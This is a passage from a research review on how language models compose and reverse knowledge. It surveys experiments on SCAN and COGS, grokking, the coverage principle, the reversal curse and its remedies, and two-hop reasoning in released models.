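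Some of these gains could come from choosing settings based on the test scores, but not the improvement from 35 to 65 per cent, which required no tuning. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this general danger and call for separate validation sets of new combinations.

Csordás and colleagues also tested networks on SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni's network had scored 13.8 per cent on these. Much of the difficulty was in deciding when to stop, because networks that encode each word's absolute position learn to end their output at positions where training examples ended. Csordás and colleagues encoded relative positions instead and used the same weights in every layer. When training included sequences of up to 26 actions, accuracy on longer ones was 100 per cent. But with Lake and Baroni's original limit of 22, no version scored more than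 20 per cent. That limit removes some combinations of words from training, and commands with those combinations make up 80 per cent of the test. Better position encoding therefore fixed the stopping problem but not the failure to compose. CFQ is a set of questions about films and other subjects that a network translates into database queries. On its hardest splits, the same improvements raised average accuracy only from about 19 to 20 per cent.

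### Practice at composing

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small standard transformer on 100,000 episodes, using a method called meta-learning for compositionality. In each episode, the network reads some study examples in an invented language and has to translate a new instruction. The language changes from one episode to the next, so the network can't rely on memorised word meanings and has to learn to work out meanings from a few examples and combine them. At test time the weights are fixed, and the network learns an unfamiliar language from its input alone. In the terms used earlier, it composes knowledge in context, using a general ability stored in its weights.

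Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task. In one version of the language, "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "lug" for a blue one. The word "fep" repeats what precedes it three times, so "dax fep" gives RED RED RED. "Blicket" alternates its two neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" gives BLUE RED. Participants had to combine such pieces to work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. With the study examples in view, they gave exactly the right sequence 80.7 per cent of the time, or 72.5 per cent when it was longer than any they had studied. The network from the most systematic training run scored 82.4 and 77.8 per cent when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers from its own probabilities, and its most probable answers were all correct.

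The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had included these kinds of errors in the training answers at roughly the human rates, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may appear. The network's accuracy is more impressive, because it had never trained on the language in the test.

They then applied the method to SCAN and COGS, creating episodes by shuffling which word has which meaning. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

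| Test | Same transformer, ordinary training | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" withheld | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" withheld | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" withheld | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, lexical gaps | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Ordinary training (the left-hand column) was already enough for most of the lexical gaps in COGS, on which the first networks had done very badly three years earlier. This transformer did much worse on "opposite right" than on "around right", whereas Loula and colleagues' recurrent network did worse on "around right". The set-ups differ in some details, but the reversal suggests that which combinations fail depends on the network as well as on the rule.

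Even with meta-learning, the network got none of the longer SCAN sequences right, and none of the three structural types in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if the test items are unlike the study examples. Practice in learning words does not give a network practice in building new sentence structures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on a different task, where a network with meta-learning handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

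### Training long past memorisation

Whether a network learns to compose facts stored in its weights can depend heavily on how long it is trained. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers to combine stored facts without writing out any steps. The models learned to do so only through grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. If the researchers had stopped training once the models got the training answers right, they would have concluded that the models had failed to learn composition.

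The ability extended further on some tasks than on others. Wang and colleagues tested composition and comparison, which sets two facts side by side (as in deciding which of two people is older). On questions that differed systematically from those in training, the models succeeded at comparison but failed at composition. This may be because the order of the layers matters for chained facts, whereas a model comparing two ages can look up both at once, in the same layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that architectures should share knowledge between layers, which fits this explanation.

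On a reasoning task with a large search space, a fully grokked transformer was almost perfect. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, had to work from text outside their weights and did badly. Both are long out of date, so the comparison may not hold for current models, but it counts against the idea that knowledge in the weights is always harder to combine than knowledge supplied as text.

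*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) followed this up with transformers that use the same weights in every layer. It found that, on familiar kinds of question, networks follow the same internal path before and after grokking. On this account, grokking fits memorised facts into a reasoning structure that already exists. A network can also generalise late without using the expected path, or acquire the path without grokking. Networks with the path learned new facts faster only in certain set-ups, and they transferred patterns of reasoning poorly to another domain.

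### The coverage principle

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely, from the training data alone, which new combinations a network should be able to handle if it only matches patterns. Suppose Paul is Peter's father, Anna's brother, Clara's uncle and David's landlord. A learner sees only the entries below, each as a question with its answer, and is not told that they all concern one man.

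| | birthplace | hobby | employer | shoe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's father | Leeds | | | |
| Anna's brother | Leeds | chess | | |
| Clara's uncle | | chess | post office | |
| David's landlord | | | | 9 |

Two fragments, or parts of an input, count as functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every context they share. With k = 1, "Peter's father" and "Anna's brother" are equivalent because they share the context "birthplace" and both give Leeds. "Anna's brother" and "Clara's uncle" are equivalent because both give chess in a shared context. One agreement is weak evidence, since many people were born in Leeds, and a larger k requires more agreements.

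A learner that knows which fragments are equivalent can then substitute one for another and expect the answer to stay the same. Asked for the employer of Peter's father, it can replace "Peter's father" with "Anna's brother" and then with "Clara's uncle". It has already seen the resulting question, whose answer is the post office. The coverage of a training set is all the inputs that such chains of substitutions connect to a training example. It includes the question about Peter's father, even though "Peter's father" and "Clara's uncle" never share a context.

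A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for naming David's landlord's employer. "David's landlord" is the only fragment that appears with "shoe size", so nothing connects it to the other three. The employer could be the post office or anything else without contradicting any training example.

Chang and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with this two-step structure, using 50 arbitrary tokens and randomly generated tables in place of people and facts. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, however long training lasted. Inside it, the networks learned examples with many shared contexts quickly and those with few contexts late, if at all. One shared context (k = 1) was usually not enough for the networks to learn an example. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage for k = 1 already included every test item made of familiar parts, but the networks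 approached perfect accuracy only with around 20,000, about a third of all possible combinations of familiar parts.

They also proved how much data a pattern matcher needs. For a two-step task with n tokens and randomly chosen examples, the number required for perfect accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

N ∝ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the data requirement by almost five, but it multiplies the number of possible inputs by eight, so the network must be trained on a smaller share of them. The exponent stayed about the same when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so in this setting a bigger model was no substitute for more data. A three-step task had a larger exponent of 2.58, which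 fell to 1.76 when the networks learned to write the intermediate results first.

The chance scores outside the coverage are weaker evidence about transformers than they seem, because the tables were random and no learner of any kind could have done better there. For example, nobody could work out from the table above who employs David's landlord. Chang and colleagues also define pattern matching as generalisation inside the coverage, so the limit on a pure pattern matcher is true by definition. Failure outside the coverage reveals reliance on pattern matching only if there is another way to reach the answer, as there is in SCAN, where a person would guess that "jump" behaves like "walk". Chang and colleagues name two such ways, using general properties of a function (for instance, that the order of its inputs doesn't matter) and reusing one operation at several steps, but they deliberately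 kept both out of their experiments.

### Whether training can supply the abstraction

The variation between seeds supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity. But whether a particular trained network has an abstraction is a separate question, and the minimal definition does not limit how much practice the network may need to acquire one. Lake and Baroni point out that people need years of education to become systematic in mathematics or logic. A mathematician who needed exercises to learn the concept of a function still has that concept.

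A network that has learned a general rule for "and" (translate what comes before it, then what comes after it) should be able to apply it to commands of any length, so the complete failure of meta-learning on long SCAN commands counts against such a rule. But a network could have the rule and still fail because it ends its output in the wrong place. Lake and Baroni tested for this in 2017 by forcing their networks to produce outputs of the right length. Accuracy rose from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent in one network and from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent in another, so stopping in the wrong place explained a small part of the first network's failure and a large part of the second's.

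High accuracy alone also does not show whether a network has formed an abstraction. In the two-step task, Chang and colleagues' transformers represented different fragments that lead to the same intermediate item in similar ways, and causal tests indicated that these groupings contributed to the answers. An internal concept of Paul that stayed the same however a question described him would look roughly like this. In another task, one part of the input affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate item. After extremely long training on nearly all the possible combinations, a network reached 96 per cent accuracy, but it represented the intermediate item separately for each value of that input, much as if it had one Paul for "father" and another for "brother". By the minimal definition, the networks in the two-step task are better described as having an abstraction.

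The successes of small networks are more informative about large language models than the failures are. With meta-learning, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no added symbolic machinery learned to combine new words systematically, which refutes any claim that the design rules this out. The failures come from networks trained only on SCAN or COGS. Such a network may have been trained on "jump" in a single context, whereas a large model's training text contains most common verbs in an enormous variety of sentences. If coverage matters, that variety should help. Chang and colleagues suggest that gaps in coverage also explain failures of large models, including the reversal curse, since statements in one direction supply no shared contexts for the other. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they tested it on random tables, and nobody can compute the coverage of a commercial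 model's training text.

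## Experiments that teach facts in one direction

Some commercial models can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son when given her name. The reason is hard to tell because nobody outside the company knows the training text. Researchers therefore fine-tune models on sentences that always give an invented person's name and description in the same order, and then ask who fits the description. Unlike small networks trained from scratch, these models have already learned about films, composers and the word "is" from ordinary text.

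### The reversal curse study

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on 90 such facts made up by GPT-4. One was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of the facts, the name came first in every training sentence, and for another 30 the description came first. The remaining 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that facts of this kind can be reversed. The models were never asked questions about these 30. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, which made 3,600 short training documents.

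The table shows how often the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer to questions worded differently from the training sentences.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50 per cent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

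The models could have learned a link from the description back to the right name that was too weak to change their answers, and these scores would not show it. To test for such a link, Berglund and colleagues gave the models each description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Thirty facts are too few to rule out a tiny effect.

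Varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama-1 and enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents did not help. In another experiment, Llama-1 models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer with this when you see that", in which the answer comes before the question. The models then answered fewer than 7 per cent of new questions correctly, compared with more than 80 per cent when the instructions put the question first.

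GPT-3 and Llama-1 are long out of date, but newer models fail in the same way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports near-zero accuracy for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash after fine-tuning on the same celebrities. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports the same result for the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model. Neither is a leading model in late 2026, but the failure has persisted with little change across several generations of models.

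The study's best-known figures, 79 and 33 per cent, come from a separate experiment on real people and are weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For those pairs only, they then asked it to name a child of the parent. It named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 33 per cent of the pairs, and scored 28 per cent by a stricter count.

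GPT-4's training text is unknown, and OpenAI may have fine-tuned it to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so caution about privacy probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4's 33 per cent success rate at naming the child is also weak evidence that it can sometimes reverse a fact, because articles about a famous parent may well name the child. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

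### Word order in ordinary training

Fine-tuning on a few thousand similar sentences is an unusual way to learn, and a model might store facts from its original training differently. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) investigated this without fine-tuning. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if a given text had slightly more weight in training. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the output "George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

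To test this directly, Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia, and estimated how much each would influence the model if it were in the training set. Sentences that ended with his name had a strong influence on the model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", even when the wording varied. Sentences that began with his name had much less influence. When they deleted the office from one of these, leaving little more than the name, its influence did not change. The remaining influence therefore came from seeing the name, and there was no sign that the model had learned what office Pfaff held.

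Translation showed a similar pattern. When a model with 52 billion parameters translated English into Mandarin, the training texts with the most influence mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print in full, the influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English after it contributed very little.

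Grosse and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because a model first processes a name it reads in its lower layers, but uses its upper layers to work out the details of a name it is about to predict. The layers have separate weights, so learning something about Pfaff as a name to predict does not directly change how the model represents Pfaff as a name it has read. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is approximate. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that they could miss generalisation that develops less directly over the whole of training. The result is still useful because a very different method, applied to ordinary training, points to the same asymmetry as the experiments with invented celebrities.

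### The same facts in a prompt

The reversal curse almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed at least 96 per cent of Berglund and colleagues' facts, and nearly all the models reversed every fact. But a model could have succeeded by copying the relevant part of the sentence in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences and separately gave the original model the whole set in its prompt, so it had to find the right celebrity among dozens. For each description, they checked whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. The model was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

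Guessing would have produced 25 per cent, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. Whatever the description, it favoured names that had been completions in its training sentences, while the correct names had always come first in training. The near-zero score therefore mostly reflects competition from other names. The model may still have a weak link from the description to the right name, so the original study's comparison of probabilities matters.

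The curse was also milder when the facts were related to one another. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, such as dogs and mammals, with their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones, so that "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles written with these words, the model reversed relations at a rate somewhat above chance. The researchers suspect that other facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may later favour "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. This would be association rather than inference, as they acknowledge, but much of what people know about the world is connected in this way too.

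Context also helped with composition. "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The model drew such conclusions more often than chance after fine-tuning, and much more reliably when the statements were in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found broadly the same result in preliminary experiments with an invented procedure resembling differentiation, where they withheld some combinations of rules from the training examples. The advantage of context was not universal, because the model still had difficulty both after fine-tuning and in context when the only fact it had about a category was its parent category.

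The celebrity result strengthens the suggestion from Evans's comparison that a model can fail to reverse facts from its training and still be able to invert the relation. Gemini had the whole set in its prompt, so it had to do more than reverse a single sentence.

### The relation and the order of the names

A model might fail to reverse a fact from its weights because it has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father", or because it cannot recall the two names in the order that training left out. The celebrity experiments do not separate these explanations well. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment that does. (Yihua Zhu, the lead author, is not the Zhu who proved the theorems about one-way training.)

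They wrote their training text from a knowledge graph, a list of facts that each link two items by a relation. The text described small groups of invented people, and they trained GPT-2-style networks on it from scratch. For most groups, the text gave each family relation in both directions, so a network could learn which relations are inverses. For 500 test groups, it gave each relation in only one direction, such as "Mark is the father of Paul". Four questions about that sentence show how the design works.

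| Question | Answer | Requires knowing that "son" inverts "father" | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark is the father of whom? | Paul | no | as in training |
| Who is the son of Mark? | Paul | yes | as in training |
| Who is the father of Paul? | Mark | no | reversed |
| Paul is the son of whom? | Mark | yes | reversed |

The networks did far worse on both questions that start from Paul. If they had not learned the inverse relation, they should have failed on both questions about sons. With 2,000 training groups, they correctly answered more than 95 per cent of questions like "Who is the son of Mark?", although the text about the test groups never said whose son anyone was. "Who is the father of Paul?" was much harder, although it uses the same relation word as the training sentence.

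A symmetric relation has no separate inverse word to learn, since if Mark is Paul's friend, Paul is Mark's friend. The gap between the two orders was still about as large for these relations as for fathers and sons. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, and in a diffusion model, which does not have to generate text from left to right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes mainly from word order rather than ignorance of inverse relations.

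The evidence that order matters is very good, but the evidence that the networks learned how inverse relations work is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also tested the networks on new people, with prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training groups. That would be odd if the same networks had used a general rule to name Mark's son. They may only have given the name that usually followed Mark's.

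With more training groups, the ability appeared suddenly. At 10,000 groups, accuracy on new people was 95 per cent for inverse relations and 97 per cent for symmetric ones. Varied wording also mattered. When each group's paragraph came in one version instead of ten, accuracy at 10,000 groups was only 13.5 and 18.7 per cent. GPT-2 small, which had already trained on ordinary text, showed a similar pattern, with accuracy on inverse relations rising from 6 per cent to 38 per cent after 30,000 groups and then jumping to 99 per cent at 50,000. As the number of groups grew, the networks trained from scratch became worse at recalling facts about the test groups, and at 200,000 they correctly answered fewer than 5 per cent of the inverse and symmetric questions about them. Adding layers helped a great deal, which suggests that the networks still had the rule but lacked the capacity to store the names.

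One would expect accuracy to rise sharply when a network acquires a rule, but the rule may be simple. For example, a network can always complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly by copying the other name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of their questions. They also tested composition by asking networks to infer a grandfather from two statements about fathers. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 groups and 47.6 per cent with 100,000. They present this as a second, weaker example of the same transition. But picking at random between the two other names in the prompt would give about 50 per cent, so this result is poor evidence that the networks had learned to compose.

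These doubts do not affect the question that needs no inverse relation, "Who is the father of Paul?" The networks had trouble with it, so a similar failure on "Paul is the son of whom?" cannot be evidence that they lacked the inverse of "father". This is less certain for large pretrained models, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure the gap between the two orders in GPT-2 small.

### Training in both directions

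If word order is the problem, one remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tests than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. Collecting more ordinary text is unlikely to achieve this, because some rare facts will appear in only one order even in a training set as large as the internet. Changing the training task also works. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported accuracy of about 80 per cent on a reversal test for GLM, a bidirectional model, and 0 per cent for Llama. A new fine-tuning method improved Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

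In the discussion under a post by Berglund and colleagues, one participant agreed that training on reversed text should help but said that it sidesteps the interesting question of why a model that learns "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". Another replied that nobody knows how people learn, and that human brains may also practise material in more than one order. The first participant's objection seems right when the aim is to test whether a model has an abstraction, because a model that has read a fact in both directions does not need to invert it to answer the reversed question.

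Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, then fine-tuned it on these along with the originals. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to about the level the model reached with the sentences in its prompt, and on some other tests it exceeded that level. This remedy is harder to dismiss because the model produced the missing statements itself, with no new information about the celebrities from outside. The model could already draw the inferences when the sentences were in its prompt, and fine-tuning on them made them available without the prompt.

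Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when a remedy works. They taught models most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn which relations are inverses, but taught the test facts in only one direction. Their main remedy was masked training, in which a model learns to fill gaps in text, much as masked diffusion models do. They also adapted it for models that read from left to right by putting a gapped copy of each sentence before the complete one.

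| Test | Masked training | Adapted for left-to-right models | Name to be recalled never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons in nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column gives the results when training never required the model to predict the source, meaning A in the forward statement "A is B". The source is the answer to a reverse question, and without practice in predicting it, reversal failed completely. Reading text from both sides was therefore not enough, which agrees with the theory that filling in A from B creates the missing entry. The differences between the first two columns are harder to interpret because, on the nonsense words and the celebrities, they compare two very different models, BERT-Large with 340 million parameters and Gemma 3 with four billion.

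Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single record of each fact that the model could use in either direction. The internal states from which the model produced the missing name in the forward and reverse statements were far apart. The two could still be directly linked if the same step always led from a fact to its reverse, much as a fixed step between word vectors sometimes leads from "man" to "woman". To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise that step, but it could not distinguish it from steps to certain other facts. In left-to-right models, the classifier confused it even with steps to unrelated facts. In masked models, it confused it mainly with steps to other facts about the same source.

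Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models most likely store the two directions as separate entries. In the toy memory, this would mean that training fills in a second table instead of teaching the model to read W backwards. The classifier could detect only linear structure, so they note that a systematic non-linear mapping between the directions remains possible. There is also some reason to expect the states to be far apart, since one leads to "Daphne Barrington" and the other to the title of her film. They respond that if the model had a unified record, a fact and its reverse should still be more closely connected than two unrelated facts.

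A model can store a fact separately for each direction and still have a general representation of the relation. The test with symbols involved 1,000 items and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Because every item took part in many facts, a bare association between two items could not identify the right answer. The models reached 100 per cent without having seen the reverse statements of the test facts, so they must have used what other facts had taught them about which relations are inverses. They seem to have abstracted the relation but stored the facts inefficiently.

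### One representation for each person

A model might do better if it had a single representation of each person. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun gave every person and relation its own learnable vector, so the network never had to read or spell a name. The training facts covered both directions of six pairs of relations for one set of people, but only one direction for another set. Ordinary transformers could then infer the missing direction. With 100,000 people in the first set, an 18-layer network reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.975. This score would be 1 if the right answer always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

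Accuracy fell to zero when Wang and Sun gave the same people two-token names. So neither the transformer design nor next-item prediction rules out learning to reverse stored facts. Ma and colleagues' experiment supports this, since single-token names were much easier to reverse than three-token names.

Wang and Sun offer two explanations for the effect of names. One resembles Grosse and colleagues' hypothesis about layers, that a network forms different representations of a person it reads about and a person it has to name. The other is interference between people with similar names. Suppose that a and b are a network's representations of two people, and that α and β are the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. A training step of size η on both people changes a by

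Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two people, which indicate how each representation should change. The second term should not be there, since it alters one person's representation because of something the network learned about the other. It grows with α·β, the overlap between the patterns, so two people called Smith interfere with each other more than a Smith and a Jones.

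To test these ideas, they built a network that predicts the representation of the next person instead of the tokens of a name. It learned to reverse many facts, but it did worse when more people shared a first or last name, especially in deeper versions. Adding a memory layer that keeps similar names apart improved its results considerably. The same layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the inconsistency between reading and naming has to be removed before the layer can help.

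In a further experiment, Wang and Sun applied reversal to composition. A network that has stored X = 5, Y = 3 and X + Y = Z can compute that the sum is 8, but it must then attach that value to Z before it can use Z in a later step. On problems with up to about 6,500 facts, their design outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. Here too, knowledge in the weights was easier to combine than knowledge in context. But the design depends on knowing in advance where the network forms its concepts and that each name belongs to exactly one person. Wang and Sun say the general problem is far from solved.

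### Inverting a function

Invented facts are arbitrary. The title "A Journey Through Time" gives no clue to its director's name, so a model can answer only if it can retrieve her name. A function is different, because someone who has found the rule can calculate the inverse.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 functions with meaningless names. Each training document gave one input and its output, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by three and rounds down, but never stated the rule. With no examples in the prompt and no chain of thought, the model could often write out a function's definition, and it could also compute inverses. To exclude lucky guesses, they compared the probability of each right answer with its probability when the prompt named a different function. The model did better than this baseline overall, but it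 was unreliable and failed to learn some functions. They also tested whether it could combine functions, but fine-tuning had included practice at adding and composing them, so those results are weaker evidence of abstraction than the results on inversion.

In these experiments, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with the celebrities. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after training on thousands. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do and made no special effort to improve the prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general. But it does suggest that the model formed some representation of the rule during fine-tuning. If it had trouble working out the rule from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have answered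 questions by recalling memorised examples and working out the rule from those.

Much of that representation may have existed already. In another of their tasks, models learned only the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, and the models could often say which country it was in because they already knew about Paris. Similarly, a model that learns a function may be attaching a new name to an operation such as division, which it learned in its original training along with the inverse. It has no such earlier knowledge of Daphne Barrington. This would explain why a model can invert a rule it was never told but fail to reverse a fact it was trained on in thirty different wordings.

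## Tests of composition and inversion on released models

The direct way to test how well a released model uses knowledge from its original training is to ask it questions and count the right answers. Experiments with invented facts provide little evidence about this. Testers rarely know what text the model was trained on, so it may have memorized the answers it gets right, and it may get others wrong because it never learned a fact it needed.

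### Two-hop questions and the compositionality gap

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts linked by an item that the question doesn't state. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model has to get from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States.

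A model that doesn't know her year of birth will probably fail, however good it is at combining facts. Ofir Press and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the compositionality gap, which counts only questions where the model knows both facts:

compositionality gap = (two-hop questions the model gets wrong despite knowing both facts) / (all two-hop questions for which it knows both facts)

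A model "knows" a fact here if it gives the right answer when asked for that fact alone. If a model knows both facts behind 200 questions and answers 130 of them correctly, its gap is 70/200, or 35 per cent. Gaps are not strictly comparable between models, because a model that knows more obscure facts has to answer more obscure questions.

The measure accounts for facts the model doesn't know, but a model can still reach the right answer through a shortcut. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model could get the Johansson question right by naming the most frequent host. Its training data might also include many texts that mention her and the United States together. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

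Balesni and colleagues describe an earlier 2024 study by Yang's group as inconclusive because accuracy varied widely by subject. They add that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions about the real world. But even this is uncertain, because filtering documents across an entire training set is difficult.

### Facts taught in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by making up 693 sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 sets, the training data also included two-hop questions with both direct and step-by-step answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included the two facts only separately.

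When the models were asked afterwards where Russ's spouse was born, they did well if they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. If they had to answer at once, they scored at chance, although they recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. Balesni and colleagues could measure how hard the right city was to predict in only two of the models. In both, it was about as hard to predict as a city taken at random from the other answers. The direct answers therefore gave no sign of even a weak link between Russ and Hay's birthplace, Showing.

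The success with chain of thought shows that the models had both facts and could use them in the right order. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to compose, because the models were trained on written answers about 450 other couples, always with the same two relations, and may have learned a single template.

Llama 3 8B's direct answers also improved when both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. The result for shared documents is hard to interpret. As Balesni and colleagues point out, if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, the model can learn to associate the two names without combining the facts.

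Their most informative experiment used one invented fact and one real one. They taught Llama 3 8B, for instance, that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. No training text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. When answering directly, it got roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions right. If it could recall both facts for about 64 per cent of the questions, and all its right answers were among these, its compositionality gap was around 70 per cent. The gap is large, but 20 per cent is well above chance, so the model did sometimes combine two facts it had learned separately.

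Balesni and colleagues find it surprising that one real fact makes such a difference. A possible explanation comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and on two-hop questions made from some of those facts. The transformers learned to answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had been the second step of a training question. It didn't matter much whether its first fact had been part of one. If the transformers had seen the second fact only by itself, they stayed near chance however long they trained.

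Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of lower and upper layers. When a network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers are never trained to look up that fact from a middle item, as a two-hop question requires. Making the upper and lower layers share weights let the networks answer every kind of two-hop question in the test.

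This would also explain Balesni and colleagues' results. In their invented sets, the models had never used Hay's birthplace as the second step of any inference. Facts about Scala appear in many kinds of text, some of which may have given the model practice in reaching such facts from an unstated middle item. Nothing in either paper confirms this, but if it is right, failures on wholly invented facts exaggerate how badly models combine what they learned in their original training.

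### Longer chains and newer models

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning turned off so that they had to answer directly. Each question chained together up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one version, the models had to recall the facts from their weights, and the test used only chains in which the model could supply every fact when asked for it alone. In another, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations.

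The large models with reported scores (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) combined two facts from the prompt every time, but two facts from their weights only 37 to 64 per cent of the time. Since they had learned every fact, their compositionality gap was 36 to 63 per cent. With three facts in the prompt, they still scored at least 94 per cent, but with six, the best model, Kimi, scored only 29 per cent. When four or more facts had to come from the weights, no model scored more than 12 per cent.

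When the prompt stated the facts under their real names, accuracy on chains of six rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using both the prompt and what they learned in training. Real names also make shortcuts possible again, so some of the gain may not come from composition. The team had removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two items that were not neighbours in the chain, but training texts can link such items even when Wikidata does not.

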